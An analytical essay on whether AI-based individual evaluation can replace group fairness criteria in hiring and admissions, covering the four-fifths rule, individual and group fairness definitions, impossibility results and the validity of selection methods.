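# Whether AI evaluation of individuals can replace group fairness criteria in selection decisions

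## Selection decisions and the claim that judging individuals well is enough

Employers and universities usually have more applicants than places. In a selection decision, they gather information about each applicant, use it to judge merit, and make offers to the applicants they rank highest. Recruiters and admissions officers used to do most of this by reading files and holding interviews, but software now does a growing part of it. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on text, can process a whole résumé, essay or interview transcript, so an organisation can judge every applicant on far more detail than a recruiter with a few minutes per file could take in. Individualised evaluation means scoring each applicant on detailed information about that applicant, without reference to group results.

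Discrimination law and research on fair algorithms have also long relied on comparisons between groups. A group criterion is a fairness requirement based on comparing a statistic between groups, such as the shares of women and men who get an offer. The groups are mostly protected groups, which are defined by a trait that discrimination law covers, such as race, sex or age. Some people argue that good individualised evaluation makes group criteria unnecessary, because once an employer judges every person accurately there is nothing left to check or equalise. Others answer that accurate scores can leave large gaps between groups, or that nobody can tell whether the scores are fair without comparing groups.

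### From application to offer

An insurance company that wants to hire claims handlers has to decide what it is looking for before anyone applies. If it uses a predictive model, it expresses that decision as a target, the outcome the score is meant to predict, such as a supervisor's rating after one year or how long a person stays.

Applicants then send in a résumé and perhaps sit a test, and the company turns this material into scores. An AI model may compare each résumé with the job description and return a number. In a recorded AI interview, the applicant answers fixed questions on camera and a model scores the answers. In a live one, a voice agent asks the questions and chooses follow-ups as it goes. A model may also rank applicants against one another, sometimes by comparing them in pairs. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, points out that the same language model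 can give different results when it scores résumés one at a time than when it chooses between two. Rozado adds that several organisations already use such models in hiring, and that some advertise "bias-free evaluations". The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, says employers use algorithmic tools because they want to save time and effort, increase objectivity, get better performance from employees and decrease bias.

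To make selection decisions from scores, a company must set a cut-off, the score above which it selects applicants. The cut-off can be a fixed pass mark, or it can depend on the number of vacancies. If the company fills ten jobs from a ranked list, the cut-off lies just below the tenth applicant's score. Ranking requires more precise scores than a pass mark does, because it treats every small difference between two applicants as meaningful.

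Most hiring uses several such steps in sequence. An AI screen might cut 200 applicants to 70, an interview might cut those to 20, and a manager might then make ten offers. Each stage has its own cut-off and can open or close a gap between groups. University admission has the same parts. The target might be college grades, the material includes essays and school records, and a committee usually makes the last cut.

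### Selection rates, base rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer selects. The adverse impact ratio is the lower group selection rate divided by the higher one. Suppose 120 men and 80 women apply to the insurance company, and an AI model gives each a score from 0 to 100. The invented figures below show the results of applying three possible cut-offs to the same scores.

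| Cut-off | Men selected (of 120) | Women selected (of 80) | Selection rates, men and women | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90 | 52 | 75% and 65% | 0.87 |
| 70 | 48 | 24 | 40% and 30% | 0.75 |
| 85 | 12 | 5 | 10% and 6.25% | 0.63 |

The ratio depends on how selective the company is as well as on how the model scores people. When two groups' average scores differ modestly, a high cut-off usually produces a lower ratio than a low one. A tool that seems harmless when it rejects only a few applicants can therefore produce a much lower ratio when the same company uses it to pick the top few.

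Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) adopted jointly with three other US federal bodies, a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The insurance company passes this four-fifths rule with a cut-off of 50 but fails it with a cut-off of 70 or 85. *Employee Selection Procedures*, from OFCCP, the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors, gives a starker example in which the ratio for women is 0.50, meaning that the employer selected them at half the rate of men.

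The guidelines treat the rule as a rough screen. A gap that fails it may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. In the middle row of the table, for example, a gap of ten percentage points in a pool this size would arise by chance about 15 times in 100 even if the model treated men and women exactly alike. With ten times as many applicants and the same percentages, chance would produce it only a few times in a million. The guidelines also let agencies treat a gap that passes the rule as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice. With 1,200 men and 800 women, rates of 40% and 34% give a ratio of 0.85, which passes, but the gap is statistically significant because chance alone would produce one so large less than once in a hundred tries.

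Failing the rule does not prove that an employer has discriminated, either. The guidelines let the employer keep a procedure with adverse impact if it can show validity, meaning that scores predict job performance. If the final offers show no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually examine each stage of the process, so an AI screen that removes many women early on could escape attention if later interviews favoured women.

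The adverse impact ratio does not account for the base rate, the share of a group's applicants who meet the standard being predicted. Suppose 60 of the 120 men and 30 of the 80 women would make good claims handlers. A perfect score, one that passed every good claims handler and nobody else, would select 50% of the men and 37.5% of the women. The ratio would be 0.75, so perfect individual judgement would fail the four-fifths rule. If 40 of the 80 women would do the job well, a perfect score would select half of each group, for a ratio of 1. A ratio of 0.75 can therefore come from a perfect score or a biased one, and the company cannot easily find out which, because it only sees the job performance of the people it hires.

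### Three versions of the claim

The claim that judging individuals well removes the need to consider groups can mean at least three things, and people on both sides of the argument switch between these meanings.

One version of the claim is that individualised evaluation should replace group criteria as a goal. On this view, the company owes each applicant an accurate judgement but does not owe anyone equal group results. If accurate judgements select 40% of the men and 30% of the women, no one is wronged. This is a moral claim, so data about the accuracy of scores cannot settle it, though facts about how the gap arose may be relevant.

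AI evaluation of individuals may also replace group fairness criteria as the rule for making decisions. The company then doesn't give women extra points, set a lower cut-off for them or hold back offers. A person can accept this rule and still care about the gap. The company could recruit more widely, rethink its target or choose a different test. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer choosing between two procedures that are about equally valid should use the one with less adverse impact. Every applicant then faces the same test and the same cut-off, but the employer has used a group statistic to help choose the test.

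Or it may replace group criteria as a test, so that no one needs to look at group results to know whether the scores are fair. Whether individual evaluation can detect unfairness in this way is partly a factual question. The insurance company's model might, for example, take off points for a two-year gap in employment when such gaps barely predict how well people handle claims and more women than men have them. The reason given for each score would look sensible on its own. Anyone who thinks individual evaluation is a sufficient test has to explain how the company would discover the problem without comparing women's results with men's. One possible answer is that the company could check each person's predicted performance against their later performance and find that the predictions were inaccurate.

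The three claims can be true or false independently. Rozado recommends hiding sex and ethnicity from the model so that it treats individuals alike, yet concludes that group-level monitoring "remains essential" because masking can fail. That is close to accepting the rule of decision while rejecting the test. Someone can also think that nobody is owed equal results and still want to adjust scores by group, purely for accuracy. If the same exam mark predicts better performance for applicants from one group than from another, interpreting it the same way for everyone misjudges individuals. Defenders of AI selection most often cite findings that AI predicts job performance better than managers do, but such a finding does not by itself establish any of the three claims.

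### Who holds the claim, and who denies it

The Harvard economist Roland Fryer has made the best-known case for letting AI pick students. In *Bring Algorithms into the Admissions Office*, a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, he called the choice of whom to admit, hire or promote "a classic statistical problem" that machine learning can solve far better than a committee. He cited a study in which algorithmic recommendations on bail could have cut crime by up to 25% without more jailing, and his own work with dozens of firms, where hiring models reduced "regrettable attrition" by 47%. These figures bear on how well the models predict, but as Fryer presents them, none shows what happened to gaps between groups.

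Jacobs (2022), in *Let AI spot disadvantaged students with high potential*, quotes an earlier version of Fryer's proposal at length. A model would use past applicants' family background, academic record, traits such as grit, and later outcomes to predict how new applicants would perform. Each institution would define performance for itself, perhaps as college grades or as income ten years after graduation. Fryer proposes this partly because race is a crude guide to disadvantage. He writes that 71% of Harvard's Black and Hispanic students come from wealthy backgrounds. But his model would still take group membership into account. It would estimate how informative a score on the SAT, the standard American admissions test, is for Black public-school students raised in the South by single mothers, and how informative it is for white private-school students from the Northeast. So Fryer replaces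 group balance as the goal, but he lets race affect how the model interprets a score and does not support treating every score alike.

Boing Boing's *Algorithms in college admissions could make discrimination worse* (2025) objected that grades, test scores and later earnings already reflect unequal schools and unequal chances, and that splitting applicants into subgroups does not correct for this. It cited St George's Hospital Medical School in London, whose admissions program in the 1980s had learned from past decisions and unfairly denied interviews to an estimated 60 candidates a year because of their sex or ethnicity. The example applies only partly to Fryer's plan, which would predict what students go on to achieve rather than copy earlier selectors' decisions. The objection to the measures of achievement still applies, as does Jacobs's more practical objection that somebody would have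 to put a number on grit.

The United States government took up the individualist side in June 2026, when the Justice Department issued the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion on the main federal statute against job discrimination. The opinion argues that the law guarantees "equal treatment, not equal outcomes" and that the 1978 guidelines push employers into decisions based on race. In a Justice Department press release, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said the opinion would let businesses "hire based on performance". But under the opinion, an employer would have to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, not that it predicts performance well. The department is therefore defending the goal version on legal grounds that do not depend on accurate evaluation. It does not go as far as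 the test version, since it still allows group statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination.

The opinion also quotes the classic statement of the opposite view, from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that the statute covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The employer had required a high-school diploma or a pass on an intelligence test. These requirements had little to do with the job and disproportionately shut out Black workers. The Court used group statistics as a test, treating unequal results as a reason to ask whether the requirements were justified, but it did not require equal results. Selective colleges went further and treated the make-up of the student body as a goal in its own right. As *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) recounts, they argued that students learn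 from classmates unlike themselves, until the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

The dispute over the test version now extends to records. The 1978 guidelines require employers to keep data showing the impact of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnic group. According to The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency planned to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, and to propose ending the record-keeping duty separately; the statute itself would not change. In July the EEOC (2026) also proposed to abolish the EEO-1, a yearly report in which larger employers count their workers by job category, sex, race and ethnicity. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reported that the agency called the data "unnecessary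 to enforce anti-discrimination laws". Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, urged readers to defend the report for the reason its title gives. For judging a selection tool, though, the EEO-1 was always less useful than the applicant records kept under the 1978 guidelines. Selection rates can be calculated from those records but not from the EEO-1, which counts the people a company employs and not those it turned away.

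## The definitions of fairness and where they conflict in hiring

Equal selection rates, which an employer can check from applicant records, are only one of several definitions of fairness that researchers use. Some definitions compare two applicants without referring to groups. Others compare groups but differ in whether they count everyone who applied, only the qualified applicants or only the people who got offers. Several of these definitions conflict. Some of the conflicts arise because scores are inaccurate, while others would remain even if the scores were perfect.

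### Comparing two applicants

The standard definition of individual fairness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, who started from the principle that a selector should treat people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. Suppose a scorer M gives each applicant a chance of an offer. A distance d(x, y) states how much applicants x and y differ in ways that matter for the job, on a scale from 0 to 1, and D measures how far apart their chances are. The scorer is individually fair if every pair of applicants satisfies

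D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Individual fairness requires that the difference in how two people are treated be no larger than the difference between them. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, the philosopher Will Fleisher gives the example of two college applicants who attended the same school and have similar grades and test scores. One comes from a less wealthy family, but wealth isn't supposed to count, so the distance between them is about 0.01. A model trained on past admissions gives the richer applicant 0.9 and the poorer one 0.7, a gap about twenty times what the rule allows. Dwork and colleagues wanted the distances to be public and open to revision, and suggested that a regulator might impose them or a civil rights organisation might propose them.

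A second definition says that a selector should never prefer the less qualified person. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, write this merit version as a condition on each applicant's chance of selection, π, and expected performance, f:

π(x) > π(y) only if f(x) > f(y)

This rule requires a judgement of who would do better, but no distances. An employer has to learn who would do better from experience, though, and while it is unsure which of two applicants is better, the rule makes it give them equal chances. Joseph and colleagues proved that this slows learning. In their simplest setting, the number of rounds a selector needs before its choices are reasonably close to the best possible grows with the cube of the number of kinds of applicant. If the number of kinds doubles, the selector needs about eight times as many rounds, compared with twice as many without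 the rule.

Joseph and colleagues say explicitly that the merit version does not require equal results for groups, but it lets the same evidence count differently in different groups. Like Fryer, they suggest that a test score might deserve less weight in a wealthy population that pays for tutors. *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection* goes further and defines a person's quality as their rank within their own population, so that a selector can compare footballers with mathematicians. If an insurance company ranked men and women separately and then selected the people with the highest ranks, it would select about the same share of each. The rule "never prefer the less qualified" can therefore produce a large gap between groups or little or none, depending on how "qualified" is defined.

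### Comparing groups

In the formulas below, S means that the company selects an applicant, Q means that the applicant is truly qualified, and L is a list of qualifications the company can see when the person applies. P is the share of people for whom a condition is true.

| Criterion | What must be equal in groups A and B | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share of applicants selected | P(S given A) = P(S given B) |
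| Parity among the equally qualified | The share selected among applicants with the same listed qualifications | P(S given L, A) = P(S given L, B) |
| Equal opportunity | The share of qualified applicants selected (the true positive rate) | P(S given Q, A) = P(S given Q, B) |
| Equalised odds | The true positive rate, and also the share of unqualified applicants selected (the false positive rate) | Equal opportunity, plus P(S given not Q, A) = P(S given not Q, B) |
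| Predictive parity | The share of selected applicants who are qualified (the precision) | P(Q given S, A) = P(Q given S, B) |

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers statistical parity well suited to employment and admissions. Dwork and colleagues think it is not enough by itself, because a selector can satisfy it while treating individuals badly. They describe firms that interview enough minority candidates to pass an audit but take less care to choose the best ones. The strongest minority candidates lose out, and the firm collects apparent evidence that interviewing minorities is a waste of time. Candidates within a group can also be poorly chosen without bad intentions. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a model with little training data on one group may pick its members almost at random,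 even if it selects the right number.

Parity among the equally qualified compares applicants who have the same qualifications, so the result depends on which qualifications the company lists. If the company lists "no gap in employment", and more women than men have gaps, much of the difference between men and women may disappear from the comparison without any change in whom the company hires. Chouldechova notes that an auditor can apply any of the group criteria in a similar way, within sets of applicants who share some characteristic.

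Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds partly to avoid having to judge individual features. Their criteria use only the true outcome, the decision and the group, so an auditor can apply them to a commercial score whose workings are secret. But Hardt and colleagues also prove that no test of this kind can distinguish between some situations, because they produce identical statistics even though one seems fair and the other does not.

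### Why the error measures conflict

The conflict between these measures became widely known through COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the data. When base rates differ, a tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates.

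The proof only requires counting. Take a group of N applicants with base rate p, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. The company selects TPR × p × N qualified applicants and FPR × (1 − p) × N unqualified ones. Precision, or PPV, is the qualified share of everyone selected:

PPV = TPR × p / [TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)]

Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

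FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and true positive rate, their false positive rates must differ. The exceptions are when precision is 100%, which makes both false positive rates zero, and when the scorer selects no qualified applicants.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 in A and 200 in B are qualified. In each group, a scorer selects 80% of the qualified applicants, and 80% of the people it selects are qualified. In A it selects 400 people, 320 of them qualified. The other 80 come from the 600 unqualified applicants, so the false positive rate is 13.3%. In B it selects 200 people, of whom 40 come from the 800 unqualified applicants, so the false positive rate is 5%. Qualified applicants have the same chance of being selected in both groups, but an unqualified applicant from A is more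 than twice as likely to be selected as one from B.

If the company insisted on a false positive rate of 5% in both groups and kept precision at 80%, then by the identity it could select only 30% of A's qualified applicants, against 80% of B's. It could instead give up equal precision. The table compares four ways of making 600 offers; where a cell has two figures, the first is for A and the second for B.

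| | Offers | Qualified people hired | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect scorer, equal precision | 400, 200 | 480 | 80%, 80% | 13.3%, 5% | 80%, 80% | 0.50 |
| Imperfect scorer, equalised odds | 370, 230 | 474 | 79%, 79% | 9%, 9% | 85%, 69% | 0.62 |
| Perfect scorer | 400, 200 | 600 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 0.50 |
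| Perfect information, equal selection rates | 300, 300 | 500 | 75%, 100% | 0%, 12.5% | 100%, 67% | 1.00 |

The perfect scorer meets both equalised odds and predictive parity, yet it selects 40% of A and 20% of B. Its adverse impact ratio is 0.5, the same as that of the imperfect scorer in the first row. A group's selection rate equals its base rate times the true positive rate divided by the precision. If the true positive rate and precision are equal across groups, the ratio of selection rates therefore equals the ratio of base rates, however accurate the scorer is. To equalise selection rates, the company in the last row has to turn down 100 qualified applicants from A and hire 100 unqualified ones from B.

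Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that are probabilities, before anyone sets a cut-off. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.7, 70% are qualified, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
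- Balance for the negative class: unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Let a be the average score of qualified people and b the average score of unqualified people, each of which must be the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate p, so p = pa + (1 − p)b, which is the same as p(1 − a) = (1 − p)b. If the two groups have different base rates, this can hold for both only if a = 1 and b = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, some score meets all three conditions, but it might be the useless one that gives everybody the same number.

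The theorem also has an approximate form, in which a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. A merely good AI evaluator therefore does not avoid the conflict. A company can't avoid it by going back to interviews either, because the theorem applies to human judges as much as to software.

A perfect scorer satisfies all the error measures, so perfect accuracy would remove the conflict among them. Such a scorer would still violate statistical parity if base rates differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues count compatibility with perfect prediction in favour of equalised odds, since that criterion rewards a company for predicting better. Someone who thinks the difference in base rates itself results from injustice will find this less persuasive, because a perfect scorer would reproduce that difference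 in its selections.

### When there are fewer places than qualified applicants

So far the company could hire everyone it judged qualified, but most employers and selective universities have fewer places than qualified applicants. Suppose the company has 300 places for the same 600 qualified applicants, and knows exactly who they are. It can fill every place with a qualified person in several ways. The second row below assumes, for illustration, that most of the very best performers are in group A.

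| How the company fills 300 places | Hired from A and B | Chance for a qualified applicant in A and B | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery among the qualified | 200, 100 | 50%, 50% | 0.50 |
| Best performers first | 240, 60 | 60%, 30% | 0.25 |
| Equal numbers from each group | 150, 150 | 37.5%, 75% | 1.00 |

All three methods have perfect precision, so predictive parity can't distinguish between them. Only the lottery meets equal opportunity. Hiring the best performers follows the merit version but gives qualified applicants from B half the chance of those from A, so perfect information about individuals no longer guarantees even equal opportunity. The company could restore equal opportunity by redefining "qualified" as "among the 300 best", but this would turn the gap in qualified applicants' chances into a gap in base rates, 24% for A and 6% for B.

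Statistical parity, however, becomes easier to meet with fewer places. With 600 places, it forced the company to hire unqualified people. With 400 or fewer, B has enough qualified applicants to fill half the places, but qualified applicants from A have a smaller chance than equally qualified applicants from B. Arguments about selective universities are often about this situation. Defenders of group balance can be right that every admitted student could do the work, while critics are also right that some applicants had better chances than others with the same or stronger records.

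Real scores are also uncertain. In *Paradoxes in Fair Machine Learning*, Gölz, Kahng and Procaccia start from a calibrated score for each group and ask how to distribute a fixed number of places under equalised odds. A company can always meet equalised odds by giving every applicant the same chance, but then it makes no use of the scores. Choosing the applicants with the highest probability of being qualified produces the largest number of qualified hires, but it can violate equalised odds. Under the rule that hires as many qualified people as possible while meeting equalised odds, an applicant's chance can fall when others withdraw, even if the number of places stays the same. Gölz and colleagues prove that no rule meeting equalised odds can avoid this and also guarantee any fixed fraction of the qualified hires that equalised odds allows. They also find that a company can add places without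 lowering any applicant's chance or giving up qualified hires.

### Whether similar treatment can define fairness

Since the group criteria conflict, one alternative is to ask only whether similar people got similar treatment. Dwork and colleagues worked out how large a gap between groups this rule would permit. They measure how far apart two groups are by the earthmover distance, which is the least total change that would turn one group's mix of applicants into the other's. Suppose all qualified applicants are at distance 0 from one another and at distance 1 from all unqualified ones. Making B look like A would mean turning 20% of B's applicants from unqualified into qualified, so the earthmover distance is 0.2. An individually fair scorer can then produce a gap in selection rates of up to 20 percentage points, which is exactly the perfect scorer's gap. If the distance between qualified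 and unqualified people were 0.5, the limit would be 10 points, so the distances determine how large a gap the rule allows.

Fleisher argues that treating similar people similarly is not enough for fairness, however similarity is measured. A college that rejects everybody treats similar applicants similarly, but applicants who would have done well there can reasonably complain. The same goes for a risk tool that adds a large, unjustified amount to everyone's score. These cases matter less when a company fills a fixed number of jobs from a ranking, because it can't reject everyone and adding ten points to every score changes no offers. But a lottery among all applicants would still treat similar applicants similarly, though few people would call it an accurate judgement of merit.

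*Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2022) presents a worse case for hiring. If a scorer is individually fair, so is one that reverses its ranking, because the differences between scores stay the same size. The rule limits how far apart two people's scores can be, but not which of them ranks higher. A dishonest employer can also reverse only part of the scale. Suppose it reverses the scores between 60 and 70, so that 61 becomes 59 and 69 becomes 51, and takes 20 points off every score above 70. No two applicants end up further apart than before. But the applicants between 60 and 70 may mostly belong to one group, and the best of them now rank below the worst of them and below people who scored 55. The merit version forbids this, which is a good reason to prefer it in selection, although it also permits a lottery.

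*Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva, 2024) considers also requiring that people who differ receive different treatment. ("Lipschitz condition" is the mathematical name for the rule that Dwork and colleagues use.) This would rule out universal rejection and the lottery, but not a completely reversed ranking, which leaves the size of every difference unchanged.

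Fleisher's other main objection is that nobody can set the distances without first deciding what is fair. He compares two universities whose admissions models use race. One university is so hostile to Black students that being white predicts success there, and its model favours white applicants. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores because they have had less access to test preparation, and treats a Black applicant with 1250 on the SAT as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Both models can satisfy the formula if the distances are chosen to fit, so the formula can't account for the moral difference most people see between them. Fleisher allows that distances might still be a useful way to collect moral judgements and apply them consistently. That seems right, but individual fairness then becomes a way to enforce a view of fairness that somebody already holds.

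The merit version has this problem too. Fleisher objects that past oppression affects who has merit, so a rule that rewards merit is likely to reproduce its effects. Equal opportunity and predictive parity also depend on a prior decision about who counts as qualified, but individual fairness demands more because it requires a number for every pair of applicants. Fleisher doubts that such numbers always exist, because some values have no common measure. A claims handler who is unusually careful may be neither better nor worse than one who is unusually kind to people in distress, and a slight improvement in one of them need not make that person the better candidate. Any employer that ranks applicants on a single score also assumes that such values can be measured on a common scale, so the objection applies to much of selection and not only to individual fairness.

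Eva asks how a company could set the distances between applicants in practice. It might use machine learning to find the features that best predict performance, and count applicants as similar if they share those features. But then it is using one predictive model to check the fairness of another, and has to ask whether the first is fair. Several models may also predict equally well while relying on different features, so two applicants could be similar under one model and very different under another. A panel of people could set the distances instead, but Eva repeats Fleisher's warning that human judges may share biases, which averaging over a larger panel wouldn't remove.

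Small technical choices can affect whether a scorer meets the individual fairness criterion. *Machine learning fairness notions (2020)*, a survey that applies individual fairness to a sample of job applicants, divides each difference in experience by the largest difference in the data. If the largest difference is ten years, two applicants with two and six years of experience are 0.4 apart. If someone with forty years more experience than the least experienced applicant joins the pool, the same two applicants are only 0.1 apart, and a scorer that treated them fairly before may no longer meet the criterion.

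More detailed information about applicants makes individual fairness a weaker test, which is a problem for anyone who hopes AI will make it sufficient. Räz proves that if the data distinguish every applicant and any two applicants count as maximally different, then any scoring system satisfies individual fairness. He shows that less extreme distance measures have the same weakness if they give enough weight to the features that make people unique. A model that reads a whole interview transcript can always find some difference between two applicants, so individual fairness constrains it only if someone has decided that most such differences do not count. Binns, whose work Räz discusses, argues that individual and group fairness only appear to conflict.

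Eva proposes applying the idea of similar treatment to groups through base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. In the example above, A's average predicted probability of being qualified should be 20 percentage points higher than B's. A model that gave A an average of 40% and B an average of 10% would fail because it exaggerates the difference. Base rate tracking doesn't need a measure of distance between individuals, but it does need base rates for all applicants, including those the employer rejected. It is also weaker than calibration within groups, which already makes each group's average score equal its base rate.

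Eva goes through six kinds of discrimination that Dwork and colleagues wanted to prevent and concludes that group criteria detect them at least as well as individual fairness does. The hardest case for this view is a scorer that swaps the scores of a strong applicant and a weak one from the same group. Base rate tracking misses the swap because the group's average doesn't change. Eva replies that comparing error rates would reveal such swaps if they affected many people. That is true, but if only one of B's 200 qualified applicants were affected, the group's true positive rate would change by at most half a percentage point, and no auditor would notice. The applicant would still have a complaint, which an employer could recognise by comparing the two files, without setting a distance for every other pair in the pool.

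## What counts as merit and how well it can be measured

Who counts as qualified depends on the target an employer chooses to predict. If the target is a poor measure of merit, an employer who relies on a model that predicts it well will misjudge people, and a more accurate model will only make those errors more consistent.

### From the job to a number

A good claims handler settles claims correctly and reasonably fast, explains decisions to upset customers, notices fraud and helps new colleagues. An insurance company keeps no record of most of this. It does have counts of claims closed, employees' start and end dates, past hiring decisions and supervisors' ratings, and it could train a model on any of them.

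Claims closed per week is a less objective measure than it looks, because it rewards haste and depends on which claims a manager gives to whom, just as a salesperson's figures depend on the territory. Length of stay counts a mediocre handler with no other offers as a success. If women leave sooner because of one unpleasant manager, a model that predicts length of stay will score women lower. The "regrettable attrition" that Fryer's hiring models reduced presumably excludes departures the firm welcomed, but someone has to judge which those were. Past hiring decisions show only whom earlier selectors liked, which is how the admissions program at St George's repeated earlier selectors' discrimination.

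Most research on selection uses supervisor ratings to measure job performance. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and found that two supervisors' ratings of the same employees correlate at 0.65 on average (0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other staff). About a third of the variation in ratings therefore reflects the individual rater or chance. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because supervisors can share a prejudice. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, add that ratings depend on how much of the work a supervisor sees and on office relationships, and that they may miss what employees know about the job.

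The measured gap between groups also depends on the choice of target. McKay and McDaniel, in *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance*, found that white employees in the United States score 0.27 standard deviations higher than Black employees on average across measures of performance. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) But an earlier review they summarise found a gap of 0.52 on work samples and 0.21 on measures of work quality. In a study of US Army soldiers, white soldiers got higher ratings for technical skill and effort, while Black soldiers got higher ratings for military bearing. Which group appeared to have more merit would therefore depend on whether the army selected for technical skill or bearing.

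### How well scores predict performance

Researchers usually express validity as a correlation between scores and performance, where 0 means the scores are useless and 1 means they predict performance perfectly. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a validity of 0.42 means that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants will be the better performer about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

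For two decades, the standard figures for how well selection methods predict job performance came from a 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that many of these figures were too high because researchers had over-corrected for range restriction. A company can only compare scores with performance among people it hired, whose scores may vary less than those of all applicants. Less variation lowers the correlation, so researchers scale it up. If a company hired the top half of applicants on the test itself, its employees' scores have about 60% of the applicants' spread, and the correction raises the correlation by about two-thirds. But in about 80% of studies, researchers tested current employees who had been hired in some other way. Their scores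 usually have at least 90% of the applicants' spread, so the correction should be small. Earlier summaries had applied the large correction to both kinds of study.

The table shows some of the revised figures from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The fourth column gives the validity that a method should exceed in about nine out of ten settings.

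| Method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | Exceeded in 90% of settings | White–Black score gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same planned questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Work sample (doing part of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
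| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.32 |

Results vary widely around these averages. Structured interviews average 0.42 but range from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings, so an employer can't assume its own interview achieves the average. The figures also don't cover AI scoring. In 2023, Sackett and colleagues said they were still waiting for enough evidence on newer methods such as automated scoring of essays and recorded interviews.

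The estimate for ability tests has since fallen again. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century and found a correlation of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after.

Some psychologists think these revisions go too far. In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (2023), Oh, Mendoza and Le object that leaving out a correction assumes that no restriction occurred. They report that employees' ability scores are on average about 70% as spread out as applicants' scores, and suggest using national data on applicants to estimate the applicants' spread when it is missing. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), Sackett and colleagues reply that they favour correcting when the information exists, but that most studies do not report how the employees were hired. Even if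 the 70% figure applied to the recent studies, the usual corrections would raise 0.16 only to 0.3 or a little more, which is still well below 0.51.

Cucina and Hayes make a stronger objection about which measure of job performance ability tests should predict. They calculate from older studies that ability tests correlate at 0.27 with supervisor ratings but at 0.49 with hands-on tests, in which employees carry out job tasks under observation. Sackett and colleagues had argued that hands-on tests show what people can do when they try their hardest, while ratings reflect what they usually do. Cucina and Hayes doubt that the distinction is so clear, since personality also predicted proficiency in Army research that included hands-on tests. Both sides may be right about the measure they prefer. An employer therefore has to decide whether it cares more about skill or everyday conduct before it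 can judge how valid an ability test is.

### The diversity–validity dilemma

Personnel psychologists have long faced a dilemma because some methods that predict job performance well also show large average score gaps between groups. On ability tests, the average Black applicant scores lower than about 79% of white applicants. When psychologists believed these tests were among the best predictors, employers seemed to have to choose between good hires and a diverse workforce.

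The revised figures make this choice easier. Sackett and colleagues calculated that leaving the ability test out of a combination of six selection methods cut validity from 0.66 to 0.46 on the old figures, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the new ones. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) also concluded that leaving out ability tests generally reduces validity little or not at all and substantially reduces adverse impact. But employers still had to give up some validity to reach an adverse impact ratio of 0.80.

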